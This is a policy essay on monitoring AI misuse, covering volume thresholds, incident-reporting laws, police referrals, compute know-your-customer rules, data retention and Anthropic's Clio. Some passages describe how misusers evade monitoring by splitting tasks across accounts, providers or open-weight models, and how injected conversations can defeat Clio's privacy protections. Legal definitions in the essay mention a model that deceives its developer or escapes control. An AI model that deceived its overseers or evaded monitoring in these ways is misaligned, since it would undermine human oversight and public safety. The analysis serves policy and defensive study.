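Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg's *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2014) compared states that restricted sales at different times. It estimated that the restrictions cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%, but found little evidence that they affected use of the drug or drug arrests. Large producers, many of them in Mexico, supplied most of the market and did not depend on American pharmacies.

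Whether the policy succeeded therefore depends on its aim. Home laboratories burn people and contaminate houses, so having fewer of them is a benefit even if people take as much of the drug as before. An AI provider's threshold could similarly succeed in part, by stopping amateurs from using the provider's model while having little effect on organisations with other sources.

### Why AI requests are harder to count

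Grams of pseudoephedrine and dollars are standard units, but an AI provider needs a classifier to decide which text counts toward a threshold, so two providers could give the same user very different totals. The pseudoephedrine limit works with so few disputes mainly because the human body limits how much of the drug one person can legitimately use. Security research and biology have no similar ceiling from which a provider could work out, for example, how many questions about viruses one person could reasonably need to ask.

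Text is also easy to copy and keep. A box of tablets gets used up, but a group can share a model's answer and keep using it. Evading the controls once therefore helps a pseudoephedrine buyer little, but it could greatly help someone seeking a dangerous biological method.

Opening a new AI account usually costs much less than recruiting a new buyer. A smurfing ring needs people who will show identification at a counter, any of whom could talk to the police. An AI user may need no accomplices if the provider doesn't check identities. Cato argues that spreading tasks across accounts, providers or open-weight models is cheaper than splitting deposits and far harder to spot. That seems right for providers that don't verify users, but somewhat too pessimistic for those that do and also link accounts.

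AI providers also have no shared record of use, only the voluntary exchanges described earlier. Banks send their reports to a single database, and more than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to share suspicions with one another through a legal channel. But only about 65,000 of the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025 mentioned such sharing, according to FinCEN. A shared record of AI use would be harder to build than the pharmacies' log, because providers would first have to agree on what to count. It would also reveal far more about users than a record of cold medicine purchases does.

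## What providers must report to governments

No law in force in December 2026 appears to require an AI provider to report a user merely for passing a volume threshold. Existing reporting laws cover serious incidents and, in some countries, illegal or dangerous conduct by particular users. The US government tried to get reports on companies that use enough computing power to train a leading model, but it revoked one requirement and seems never to have finalized another.

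A volume threshold can still lead to a report indirectly. If a provider investigates a high count and finds something the law covers, it may have to report that finding.

### Serious incidents

Since January 2026, California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has required companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

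Most of the law's definition of an incident concerns the model rather than its users. It covers deaths or injuries after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or after the developer loses control of the model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

Under SB 53, a provider would normally have to report a customer's misuse only if it caused harm from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or certain other crimes without meaningful human oversight, or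 escaped control.

A flagged account does not meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Even an account whose owner was clearly trying to build a biological weapon would probably not meet it until the weapon had hurt someone. The 24-hour rule doesn't change this, because it applies only once there is a critical safety incident. A provider that stopped an attack in time could call the police, but SB 53 would not clearly require it to tell anyone.

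The definition also leaves out most hacking done with a model's help, because an attack that a person directs seems to fall outside this part of the definition, however much damage it does. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, people made decisions at several points in each break-in, so the attacks arguably had meaningful human oversight. The same is true of the attacks that a hacker allegedly made on Mexican government bodies using Claude.

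New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same definition of an incident. Developers will have to report incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, according to the act's final text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. New York also requires notice within 24 hours in cases of imminent danger. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) notes that this notice does not replace the report to the state.

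California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, but the law does not define "discovers", as Mondaq points out. Suppose a reviewer finds strong evidence on 1 March that a customer used a model in a deadly attack, and the company confirms it on 20 March. A report would be due in New York by 4 March, but in California the company could argue that it had until 4 April.

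In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act places a similar duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, requiring them to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025) identify Article 55 as the source of this duty, but cover only a separate duty for high-risk AI systems. The safety chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets specific deadlines for reports under Article 55.

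The European definition is much broader than the American ones. One death can be enough, even if the model contributed only indirectly. Under the code, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm also counts, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). A user's successful attack on a hospital could therefore lead to a report in Europe but not in California. An account flagged before any harm has occurred would still not count.

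| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same as California | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breach of fundamental rights, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
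| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or police or another authority if danger is imminent | Department of Financial Services, plus police or another authority if danger is imminent | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
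| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Does a flagged account count? | No | No | No |

For a hypothetical company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty is $1 million in California and $1.5 billion in the EU. The American penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but neither American law sets a civil penalty for those that don't.

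Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, so providers in Europe still have some discretion. To make reporting less threatening, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The firm is unsure whether this principle will hold in practice.

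Other American rules leave large gaps. Illinois has a law similar to California's that starts in 2027 and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. CNA reported in September 2026 that no federal system generally required companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour, although members of Congress had introduced bills. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, which is a different test from whether it endangers the public.

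*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose authors include Marta Ziosi, argues that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One way to do that would be to count thwarted attacks as serious incidents. Thwarted attacks are probably much more common than completed ones, and they show what attackers tried and which safeguards worked.

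### Making a provider keep its own promises

SB 53 could also make a volume threshold legally binding. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If a developer promises in its framework to monitor accounts and investigate those above a certain volume of use, then quietly stops, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. New York will have a similar rule.

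A developer can change its framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. This might discourage a developer from cutting its review staff. But a developer could avoid the problem by promising very little at the start, because neither law requires account monitoring or sets a minimum standard for it. Developers may also withhold details from the public where security requires secrecy.

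Both laws place these duties on the company that trained the model. A business that only offers someone else's model has no such duty, even if it can see its customers' accounts and the developer can't. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that buying an ordinary AI application does not by itself make a business subject to the developer requirements.

### Reporting particular users

The United States has no general law that requires an AI provider to report a dangerous user to the police. The main exception is that online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible after learning of it. A very large service that knowingly and wilfully fails to do so can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence.

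For other dangers, federal law mostly permits services to report but does not require them to. The Stored Communications Act restricts when many online services can disclose the content of people's messages, but it allows them to share it with the government if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. It is not entirely clear how this 1986 law applies to conversations with an AI model.

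Providers set their own standards for referrals. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it might refer a case to the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Anthropic made at least two referrals in 2026. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes them, based on news reports.

In the first case, a user told Claude on a Friday in August that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic banned the account and contacted the San Francisco police the following Tuesday. The man said he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by early September. Six weeks later, a woman in Florida wrote that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Automated monitoring flagged her messages, a review team read them, and Anthropic reported her.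 She was charged with a felony. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

A few messages were enough in both cases, so a volume threshold would have added nothing. Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, or how serious a threat has to be. He does not object to the referrals themselves. The delay in San Francisco, from Friday afternoon to Tuesday morning, shows why speed matters. It lasted more than three days, while California and New York allow only 24 hours when an incident that meets their definitions poses an imminent danger.

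### The debate after Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June because of conversations about violence. Staff had considered telling the police, but the company decided the case did not meet its standard at the time, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

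The attacker had also opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released the attacker's name. OpenAI later relaxed its standard for referrals and told the Canadian government that it would report the first account if it were discovered under the new rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April.

Canadian ministers demanded an explanation and raised the possibility of legislation. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for a common standard for when AI companies must report threats, which would at least prevent each company from choosing its own in private. Canada does not appear to have adopted a general duty to report threats by December 2026.

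A word such as "imminent" may be too strict for someone who plans an attack over months, as more than seven months passed between the ban and the shooting. But a looser standard would send the police many more people who are writing fiction, venting or joking. Suppose that a provider bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent conversations, and five of these users go on to attack someone. If it refers all 10,000, the police get 2,000 names for every attacker. If a stricter standard selects 200 accounts that include two of the attackers, the police get 100 names for each attacker, but the provider reports nothing about the other three. (These numbers are invented.)

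A referral is only useful if the police can act on it. An officer could probably visit most of the people named in 200 detailed reports a year, but with 10,000 would have to choose whom to visit while knowing less about the conversations than the provider's reviewers did. Being questioned by armed police can be dangerous, particularly for someone in a mental health crisis, so unnecessary referrals do more harm than unnecessary inquiries by a provider.

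### Duties in China and Europe

China's interim rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, give providers a general duty to act when they discover that a user is using the service for illegal activities. The provider must take measures such as warning the user, limiting functions or ending the service, and must keep records and report the matter to the relevant authorities. The rules do not set a number of days for reporting. Penalties depend mainly on other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, but the authorities can also issue warnings, order changes and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

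The number of requests does not by itself trigger China's reporting duty, though it could lead a provider to discover something that does. The duty also covers far more than weapons building. Chinese law prohibits some political speech, so the duty could require a provider to report a dissident. Anyone copying the Chinese approach elsewhere would need to limit it to specific serious crimes.

The EU's Digital Services Act has a narrower rule for hosting services, which store information that their users supply. If such a service suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, it must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned. Fines can reach 6% of annual worldwide turnover. Whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is unsettled. If it does, a provider whose reviewer finds a user planning a biological attack would probably have to tell authorities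 in Europe before anyone was hurt, even though the plan would not be a serious incident under the AI Act.

### When a company becomes an agent of the state

An American law could go further and require providers to search their users' conversations for signs of danger, but this might make it harder to convict the people the providers catch.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. It does not restrict a company that checks its customers' messages for its own reasons, so police can generally use what the company chooses to give them. But if the government requires the search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. The search may then need a warrant, which no provider could get for millions of users. If a court finds the search unlawful, it can exclude the evidence, and the prosecution may fail.

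In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the US Supreme Court considered federal rules on drug and alcohol tests for railway workers. Some required tests after accidents, while others only allowed railways to test. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied even to the optional tests, because the government had done so much to encourage them. It still upheld the warrantless tests as reasonable for railway safety. So a legal duty to search wouldn't necessarily be unconstitutional, but each prosecution that relied on evidence from such a search would probably begin with a dispute about the search.

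Congress avoided much of this problem in the law on child abuse material. Services must report the material they know about, but the law explicitly does not require them to look for it. Many large services scan for it anyway, and courts have generally held that they do so as private companies. A law on dangerous AI use could likewise require providers to report attempted attacks that their reviewers find, without requiring any particular monitoring.

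Police may also need a warrant to examine what a provider sends them. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that investigators needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had matched to known abuse images, because no Google employee had looked at them. Other appeals courts have been more permissive in similar cases. Automatically forwarding flagged conversations could raise the same problem on a larger scale, since a classifier's result for an unfamiliar conversation is much less certain than a match with a known image. Human review before a referral would protect innocent users and probably make the evidence easier to use.

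Reporting only the number of requests an account makes might be legally safer than reporting their content. The Supreme Court has upheld requirements that banks report cash transactions, and has held that customers have little constitutional protection for ordinary bank records. Courts have given more protection to the content of emails and, since 2018, to detailed records of a phone's location. The total number of requests on an invoice looks more like a bank record. A count of flagged requests is harder to classify, because the provider has to analyse the content of every conversation to produce it.

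### Counting computing power

Compute providers are mainly cloud companies that rent AI chips to customers, who use them to train and run their own models. These companies can measure very heavy use without reading customers' data. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require providers to verify the customers who use the most computing power.

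Under the proposal, a cloud company checks who owns and runs a customer, and what it wants the chips for, once the customer's total computing operations approach a set level. The company reports the customer to the government only if it fits a high-risk profile. Possible warning signs include unclear funding, links to a country of concern, a place on a US trade blacklist, and a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need.

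Egan and Heim suggested setting the initial threshold at the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. The 10^26 operations in later American rules are a convenient figure for working out the scale. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what a widely used Nvidia chip, the H100, achieves in an efficient training run. Then

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

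which is about 69 million chip-hours. A customer would need 25,000 chips for about 116 days. At an invented price of $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be almost $140 million.

Cloud companies charge for chips by the hour, so they already record how much each customer uses. They can also predict when a customer will reach the threshold. The customer with 25,000 chips uses less than 1% of the allowance each day, so a company that began its checks at 80% of the allowance would have about 23 days to finish them before the customer reached the threshold.

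A rule that converts chip-hours to operations has to specify whether to use a chip's theoretical or actual speed, and companies have to record the type of chip as well as the hours. The chip in the example can theoretically perform about 10^15 operations a second, two and a half times as many as it achieves in practice. If the cloud company used the theoretical speed, it would count 10^26 operations after only 28 million chip-hours. A newer chip five times as fast would reach the threshold in a fifth of the time.

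Bills also do not show what the customer did with the chips. A company that trains a new model and one that serves an existing model to millions of people could receive identical bills. Egan and Heim suggest looking at how the chips are connected and how long the customer uses them, since these tend to differ between the two kinds of work. They want to avoid inspecting customers' data or code, which some cloud services already make technically impossible to inspect.

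Customers could try to split their use between cloud companies or present themselves as several firms. Egan and Heim therefore recommend that cloud companies share information with each other, but warn that antitrust law may restrict this. Splitting a training run is harder than splitting cash deposits because the chips normally have to exchange large amounts of data while they work, though it may become easier as training methods improve.

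The threshold would need regular review. Training tends to use more computing power every year, so a fixed threshold covers more companies over time. Developers also learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, so some dangerous models may fall below the threshold. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss smaller models that raise concerns about chemical or biological weapons.

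The threshold of 10^26 operations can reveal who is training a powerful model, but it would miss almost everyone whom account monitoring is meant to find, such as people asking a model for help with a weapon. Suppose a model performs 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes, and a misuser needs 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each. Those answers take about 2 × 10^16 operations, or less than a minute on one chip in the example. The threshold is five billion times higher.

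### The American rules on computing power

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Commerce Department, including the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. At the speed assumed above, 10^23 operations would take about 69,000 chip-hours, or 100 chips for 29 days, which a well-funded university laboratory might manage. The order also required reports on very large computing clusters.

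President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, so developers no longer have to report to the federal government when they cross the 10^26 threshold. California and New York still use the threshold to determine which developers must publish frameworks and report incidents.

The Commerce Department had also proposed a rule in January 2024 requiring American cloud infrastructure providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. These companies would also have had to report, within 15 days, when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Violations could have led to civil or criminal penalties under the law on economic emergencies.

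The rule's identity checks were based on an order from the end of Trump's first term, but its reporting requirements for AI training were based on the Biden order that Trump later revoked. The department does not appear to have issued a final version. Cloud companies must still obey sanctions and export controls, which can require them to find out who some of their customers are, but these laws don't require them to report everyone who uses a lot of computing power.

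If a government revives the idea, penalties will matter. Egan and Heim note that from 1972 to 1985, American regulators did not enforce the duty to report large cash transactions, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports. Cloud companies might also fail to comply with a rule if there are no inspections.

### The model theft bill

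The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act targets foreign companies that distil American models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April 2026, but it does not appear to have become law by December 2026. After the committee's vote, Just Security wrote that the bill might become part of the annual defence bill, but would still need approval from both chambers and the president's signature.

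The bill assigns most duties to the government. Within 180 days, officials would have to identify the foreign organisations that have extracted capabilities from American models and the networks that supply them with fraudulent accounts. They would publish a list of the attackers and report to Congress 30 days later, with annual updates for three years. The president could block the property of listed organisations, and officials would consider adding them to a trade blacklist.

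Model providers could voluntarily share evidence with the government through a confidential channel. A voluntary system may work fairly well for distillation, because providers want the government to act against companies that copy their models. Anthropic told American officials about the alleged Alibaba campaign though no law required it to. A provider has less to gain from reporting a customer who tried to build a weapon with its model, since the report could draw attention to the provider's own failures.

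The bill could still create work for other companies. If the government put a Chinese laboratory on the trade blacklist, American cloud companies and resellers of AI access would have to screen their customers for links to it. Industry groups have raised this concern. Just Security's article calls it legitimate but supports using the powers carefully.

### Three designs for a future duty

A future law could require automatic reports on every account above a volume threshold, reports only on accounts that a reviewer considers suspicious, or statistics that don't identify anyone. In the earlier example of a million accounts, 100 of them belonging to attackers, the cruder threshold flagged 1% of legitimate accounts and the finer one flagged one in 10,000. Automatic reporting would therefore send the government data on about 10,000 legitimate accounts under the cruder threshold and about 100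 under the finer one.

| Design | Users reported with the cruder threshold | Users reported with the finer threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic reports | 10,090, of whom 90 are attackers | 190, of whom 90 are attackers |
| Reports after a failed inquiry | 586, of whom 86 are attackers | 91, of whom 86 are attackers |
| Aggregate statistics | None | None |

Automatic reports are simple to enforce, and they stop a provider from protecting a valuable customer by deciding that nothing is wrong. But with the cruder threshold, more than 99% of the people reported would be innocent. Each provider would also count with its own classifier, so totals would not be comparable across providers. Investigators already open very few of the cash reports that banks file automatically.

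This design makes more sense for computing power. Few customers can use 69 million chip-hours, nearly all of them are companies, and the reports don't need to include anything customers have written. Even then, the government would learn only that a customer might be training a powerful model, and would have to ask why.

Reports based on judgement are better suited to individual users. A law could require a report when a reviewer finds specific evidence that someone is attempting serious violence, a biological attack or an attack on critical infrastructure. The deadline could be 24 hours after the finding if the danger is imminent and 72 hours otherwise. The report would have to explain what the reviewer found.

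The law would also have to protect providers that reasonably decide not to report, or they would report every borderline case, as the Cato Institute fears with KYC laws. It could let a provider clear an account without penalty as long as the provider records its reasons. American drug wholesalers can already do this when they investigate unusual orders.

Deciding whether to tell users they have been reported is harder. American banks are not allowed to reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report, because a warning could help a criminal hide evidence. If AI providers followed the same rule, an innocent researcher could not correct a mistake in a police file. A reasonable compromise would be to delay the notice during an active investigation, then require it after a fixed period unless a judge extends the delay.

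Aggregate statistics would let a regulator judge whether a provider takes its monitoring seriously, though they would not help the police find an attacker. The provider could report how many accounts it flagged in each category, how many it reviewed, cleared, restricted and referred, and how long reviews took. It would also need to disclose changes to its classifiers. For very rare categories, it could add a little random noise to the published numbers so that nobody can identify an individual customer.

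California will publish more limited statistics. Its first annual summary of critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's will follow in 2028. Flagged accounts do not count as incidents, so these summaries could be almost empty even in a year when providers stopped many attempted attacks.

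The best combination is probably mandatory statistics from every large provider, plus reports that name users only after human review. If the law requires providers to report only what their reviewers find, they have a reason to review as little as possible, but ordering them to search more may conflict with the Fourth Amendment. Statistics would show whether a provider had flagged 10,000 accounts and reviewed only 12, without giving the government anyone's conversations.

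## Limiting what staff and stored records reveal

Users can lose privacy long before a provider reports anything to a government. Reviewers may read their conversations, and thieves or courts may later obtain whatever the provider has kept. The provider needs very little of this information to compare a count with a threshold, but much more to conduct an inquiry.

Suppose a virologist asks a model about an experiment and mentions in the same conversation that she is ill. A classifier labels two of her requests as risky, which adds two to her count of flagged requests. A few weeks later the count passes the threshold, so a reviewer reads the conversation, asks her for a photo ID and writes a note about the case. The provider now has five kinds of record about her: the conversation, the classifier's labels, the count, the ID and the reviewer's note.

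| Record | What it can reveal | Why the provider wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Text of requests and responses | Almost anything, including her illness and unpublished research | To check whether a flag was correct |
| Classifier labels | That she asked about a dangerous subject, and when | To count flagged requests |
| Counts | How often she did so | To compare with the threshold |
| Identity documents | Her legal name, face and date of birth | To confirm who she is and find duplicate accounts |
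| Reviewers' notes | That someone suspected her, and anything the reviewer copied from the conversation | To explain decisions and handle appeals |

Records kept after the text is deleted can still harm a user. A label such as "biological weapons" next to her name could damage her career even if the classifier was wrong, and without the text she would find it hard to prove the mistake.

### Keeping the count without the text

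A provider can run its classifier while the model is answering, save only the account number, time, category and severity, and discard the text. With a score that fades over time, like the one described earlier, the provider can store just one number per account.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI do something like this for customers with zero data retention. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its rules. OpenAI applies its thresholds for suspicious cyber activity to these customers too.

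A reviewer who has only labels can learn little from an inquiry. Fourteen flags for penetration testing may mean that the user attacked a bank, that they tested a client's server, or that the classifier made a mistake. The reviewer can ask for a contract but can't check whether it names the systems in the requests. The provider also can't run an improved classifier on old traffic or link accounts by comparing their prompts. Labels alone can therefore justify questioning the user or temporarily restricting access, but seldom a permanent ban.

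Keeping the text for a short time is a compromise, but it works poorly against slow misuse. In the earlier example of a cumulative score, the provider flagged a professional in the sixth month, after 53 flagged requests. If the provider had deleted all text after 30 days, the reviewer could have read only about ten of those requests.

Providers often deal with this by keeping flagged text longer, which can expose many innocent people. In the example of 10 million accounts, ordinary users averaged 0.2 flagged requests a month, or about 2 million in total, while the 100 misusers made about 1,000. If the provider kept all flagged text for a year, only about one stored request in 2,000 would come from a misuser.

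The provider could instead delete flagged text after a month unless the account had at least three flagged requests in that time. It would then keep about 35,000 requests from ordinary users each month instead of 2 million, while still keeping the text from over 99% of the misusers. This would do little to protect the privacy of security professionals, though, since most of them make at least three flagged requests in a typical month.

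### Showing reviewers less

Staff don't need to see everything at once. A reviewer could start with the labels and counts, then read an automated summary, the flagged requests and finally the surrounding conversation, stopping as soon as the case is clear. If summaries cleared nine in ten of the 10,090 accounts flagged by the cruder threshold in the earlier example, reviewers would read the text of about 1,000 accounts. (The nine in ten is invented.)

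According to an older version of Microsoft's guide to abuse monitoring, an AI model checks prompts and responses before any human review. It processes them only to confirm the earlier analysis, and the monitoring system doesn't store what the model reviews. If an employee then has to review the material, a team manager must approve that specific request for access, and the employee must use a specially secured computer. Only staff in the European Economic Area review material from services deployed there.

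A provider can also store users' identities separately from their conversations. Reviewers would see a random case number instead of a name, while another team held the table linking case numbers to names and photo IDs. Reviewers would ask that team to contact a user only if the conversation called for it. A thief would have to break into two systems to match names with conversations. But people often identify themselves in what they write, so the text needs protection too.

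Redaction removes some of these details. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that finds and masks personal information in text. A provider could run such a tool before a reviewer opens a case. However, a description of a rare illness may identify someone even without a name. Redaction can also hide what the reviewer needs, such as the name of the company whose server the user wanted to attack. A reviewer should therefore be able to request a particular hidden detail and give a reason.

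Access logs discourage staff from reading stored conversations out of curiosity. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff can't read retained conversations by default. Only a small group of approved reviewers can do so, through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. A tamper-proof log records every access. The log is useful only if someone checks it, and eligible organisations can get audit logs of access to their own data, which gives an outsider a chance to notice abuse.

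### Current retention rules

Thirty days has become the usual retention period for business customers. OpenAI keeps its API monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if required by law or reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. Microsoft Q&A (2025) gives the same period for OpenAI's models on Azure.

Anthropic requires text from what it calls covered models, its most capable and potentially most dangerous ones, to be kept for at least 30 days. The rule began in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as added in November. The company deletes the text automatically after the retention period unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it longer.

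| Arrangement | Text the provider keeps | Who at the provider can read it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, standard | Up to 30 days, with exceptions for law and safety | Authorised reviewers |
| OpenAI, zero data retention or modified monitoring | None in monitoring logs, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | Reviewers of those images only |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | Encrypted monitoring logs | Nobody, unless the law requires it |
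| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag | Reviewers |
| Anthropic, covered models | At least 30 days, longer for investigations or legal reasons | A small approved group |
| Microsoft, standard | Up to 30 days | Authorised employees, if automated review is unavailable or uncertain |
| Microsoft, modified monitoring | None | Nobody |

OpenAI's zero data retention and modified monitoring treat monitoring logs the same way, but modified monitoring lets OpenAI store text for product features, such as continuing an earlier conversation. Zero data retention switches off much of that storage. Some features still store data under it, so a customer has to check each one. A feature that speeds up repeated prompts may also hold encrypted intermediate data for up to 24 hours.

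OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw these arrangements for particular models and customers after written notice. Under Private Retention, it stores the customer's text but excludes it from human review. It can impose Safety Retention if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severely risky activity, and staff may then read what the classifiers flag.

Zero data retention also applies only to the provider's records. Microsoft staff have explained that a customer's own application logs, saved chats and files remain. A company that uses a model with zero data retention may still store every question its employees ask.

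### Monitoring patterns under zero data retention

Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Labels may be enough to catch someone who sends hundreds of variations of a refused request, if the classifier flags most of them. They help much less against the espionage campaign described earlier, because its tasks looked harmless one at a time.

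Many of Anthropic's customers, especially in regulated industries, had difficulty using models that required data retention. In August OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Axios's *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's retention requirement.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the text can stay on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. If they find one, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert but none of the text. The customer gets the full alert and can share the relevant text with OpenAI to appeal.

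This lets OpenAI monitor more than single requests, but its staff still can't check an alert themselves. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that the company had given few details on how the system would handle false positives. A hospital that gets a mistaken alert would have to show OpenAI some of its text or persuade the company that the alert was wrong without showing it.

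In early September, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer can store the text in its own cloud account, and Anthropic's automated systems send alerts to the customer's staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must now find people to review those alerts.

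A bank's own security team is probably better placed than Anthropic to recognise a stolen password or an employee who is misusing the model. But if the customer is the attacker, an alert only warns them. The provider therefore has to vet customers carefully before agreeing to send them alerts, and still needs some signal of its own to decide when to restrict or suspend them. The provider may also find it harder to link accounts if each customer's text is stored separately.

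Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, it lets eligible organisations use its Fable models with zero data retention, mainly for their own internal applications. This leaves Anthropic without the stored history it considers necessary for detecting some serious misuse. That seems a tolerable risk for established companies that Anthropic has approved, and its real-time classifiers still check their requests.

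### Clio and patterns across many users

A provider sometimes wants to know what its users are doing in general, without investigating any of them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built for this purpose. It works in six steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation, for instance by stating its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then uses these numbers to put similar conversations into clusters.
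3. The system discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. Another model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.
6. The system arranges the clusters into broad and narrow categories, which analysts can explore.

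Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also ran it on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. They counted details about small groups, such as a business with 15 employees, as private too. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

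These results do not apply to finding misusers. Clio's output describes clusters rather than accounts, and the minimum sizes remove the small clusters that one person building a weapon would produce. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore runs Clio without the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. This version helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Reviewers looked at the accounts before Anthropic removed them. The reassuring privacy results apply to the ordinary version, so they aren't evidence that this one is equally private.

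The ordinary version can still help a provider set its thresholds. Tamkin and colleagues compared a model's ratings of how concerning conversations were with the decisions of Anthropic's safety classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, some programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. If a provider finds a cluster of wrongly flagged conversations, it can correct the classifier and reduce many people's counts without investigating each person.

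Later research has cast doubt on Clio's privacy protections. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations mixed with real conversations from a public collection. They assumed an attacker could add specially written conversations to the data and read the resulting summaries. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, the attacker could recover the medical history from up to 65% of the target conversations, and was almost always right when confident. The attack worked on fewer targets when the collection was larger.

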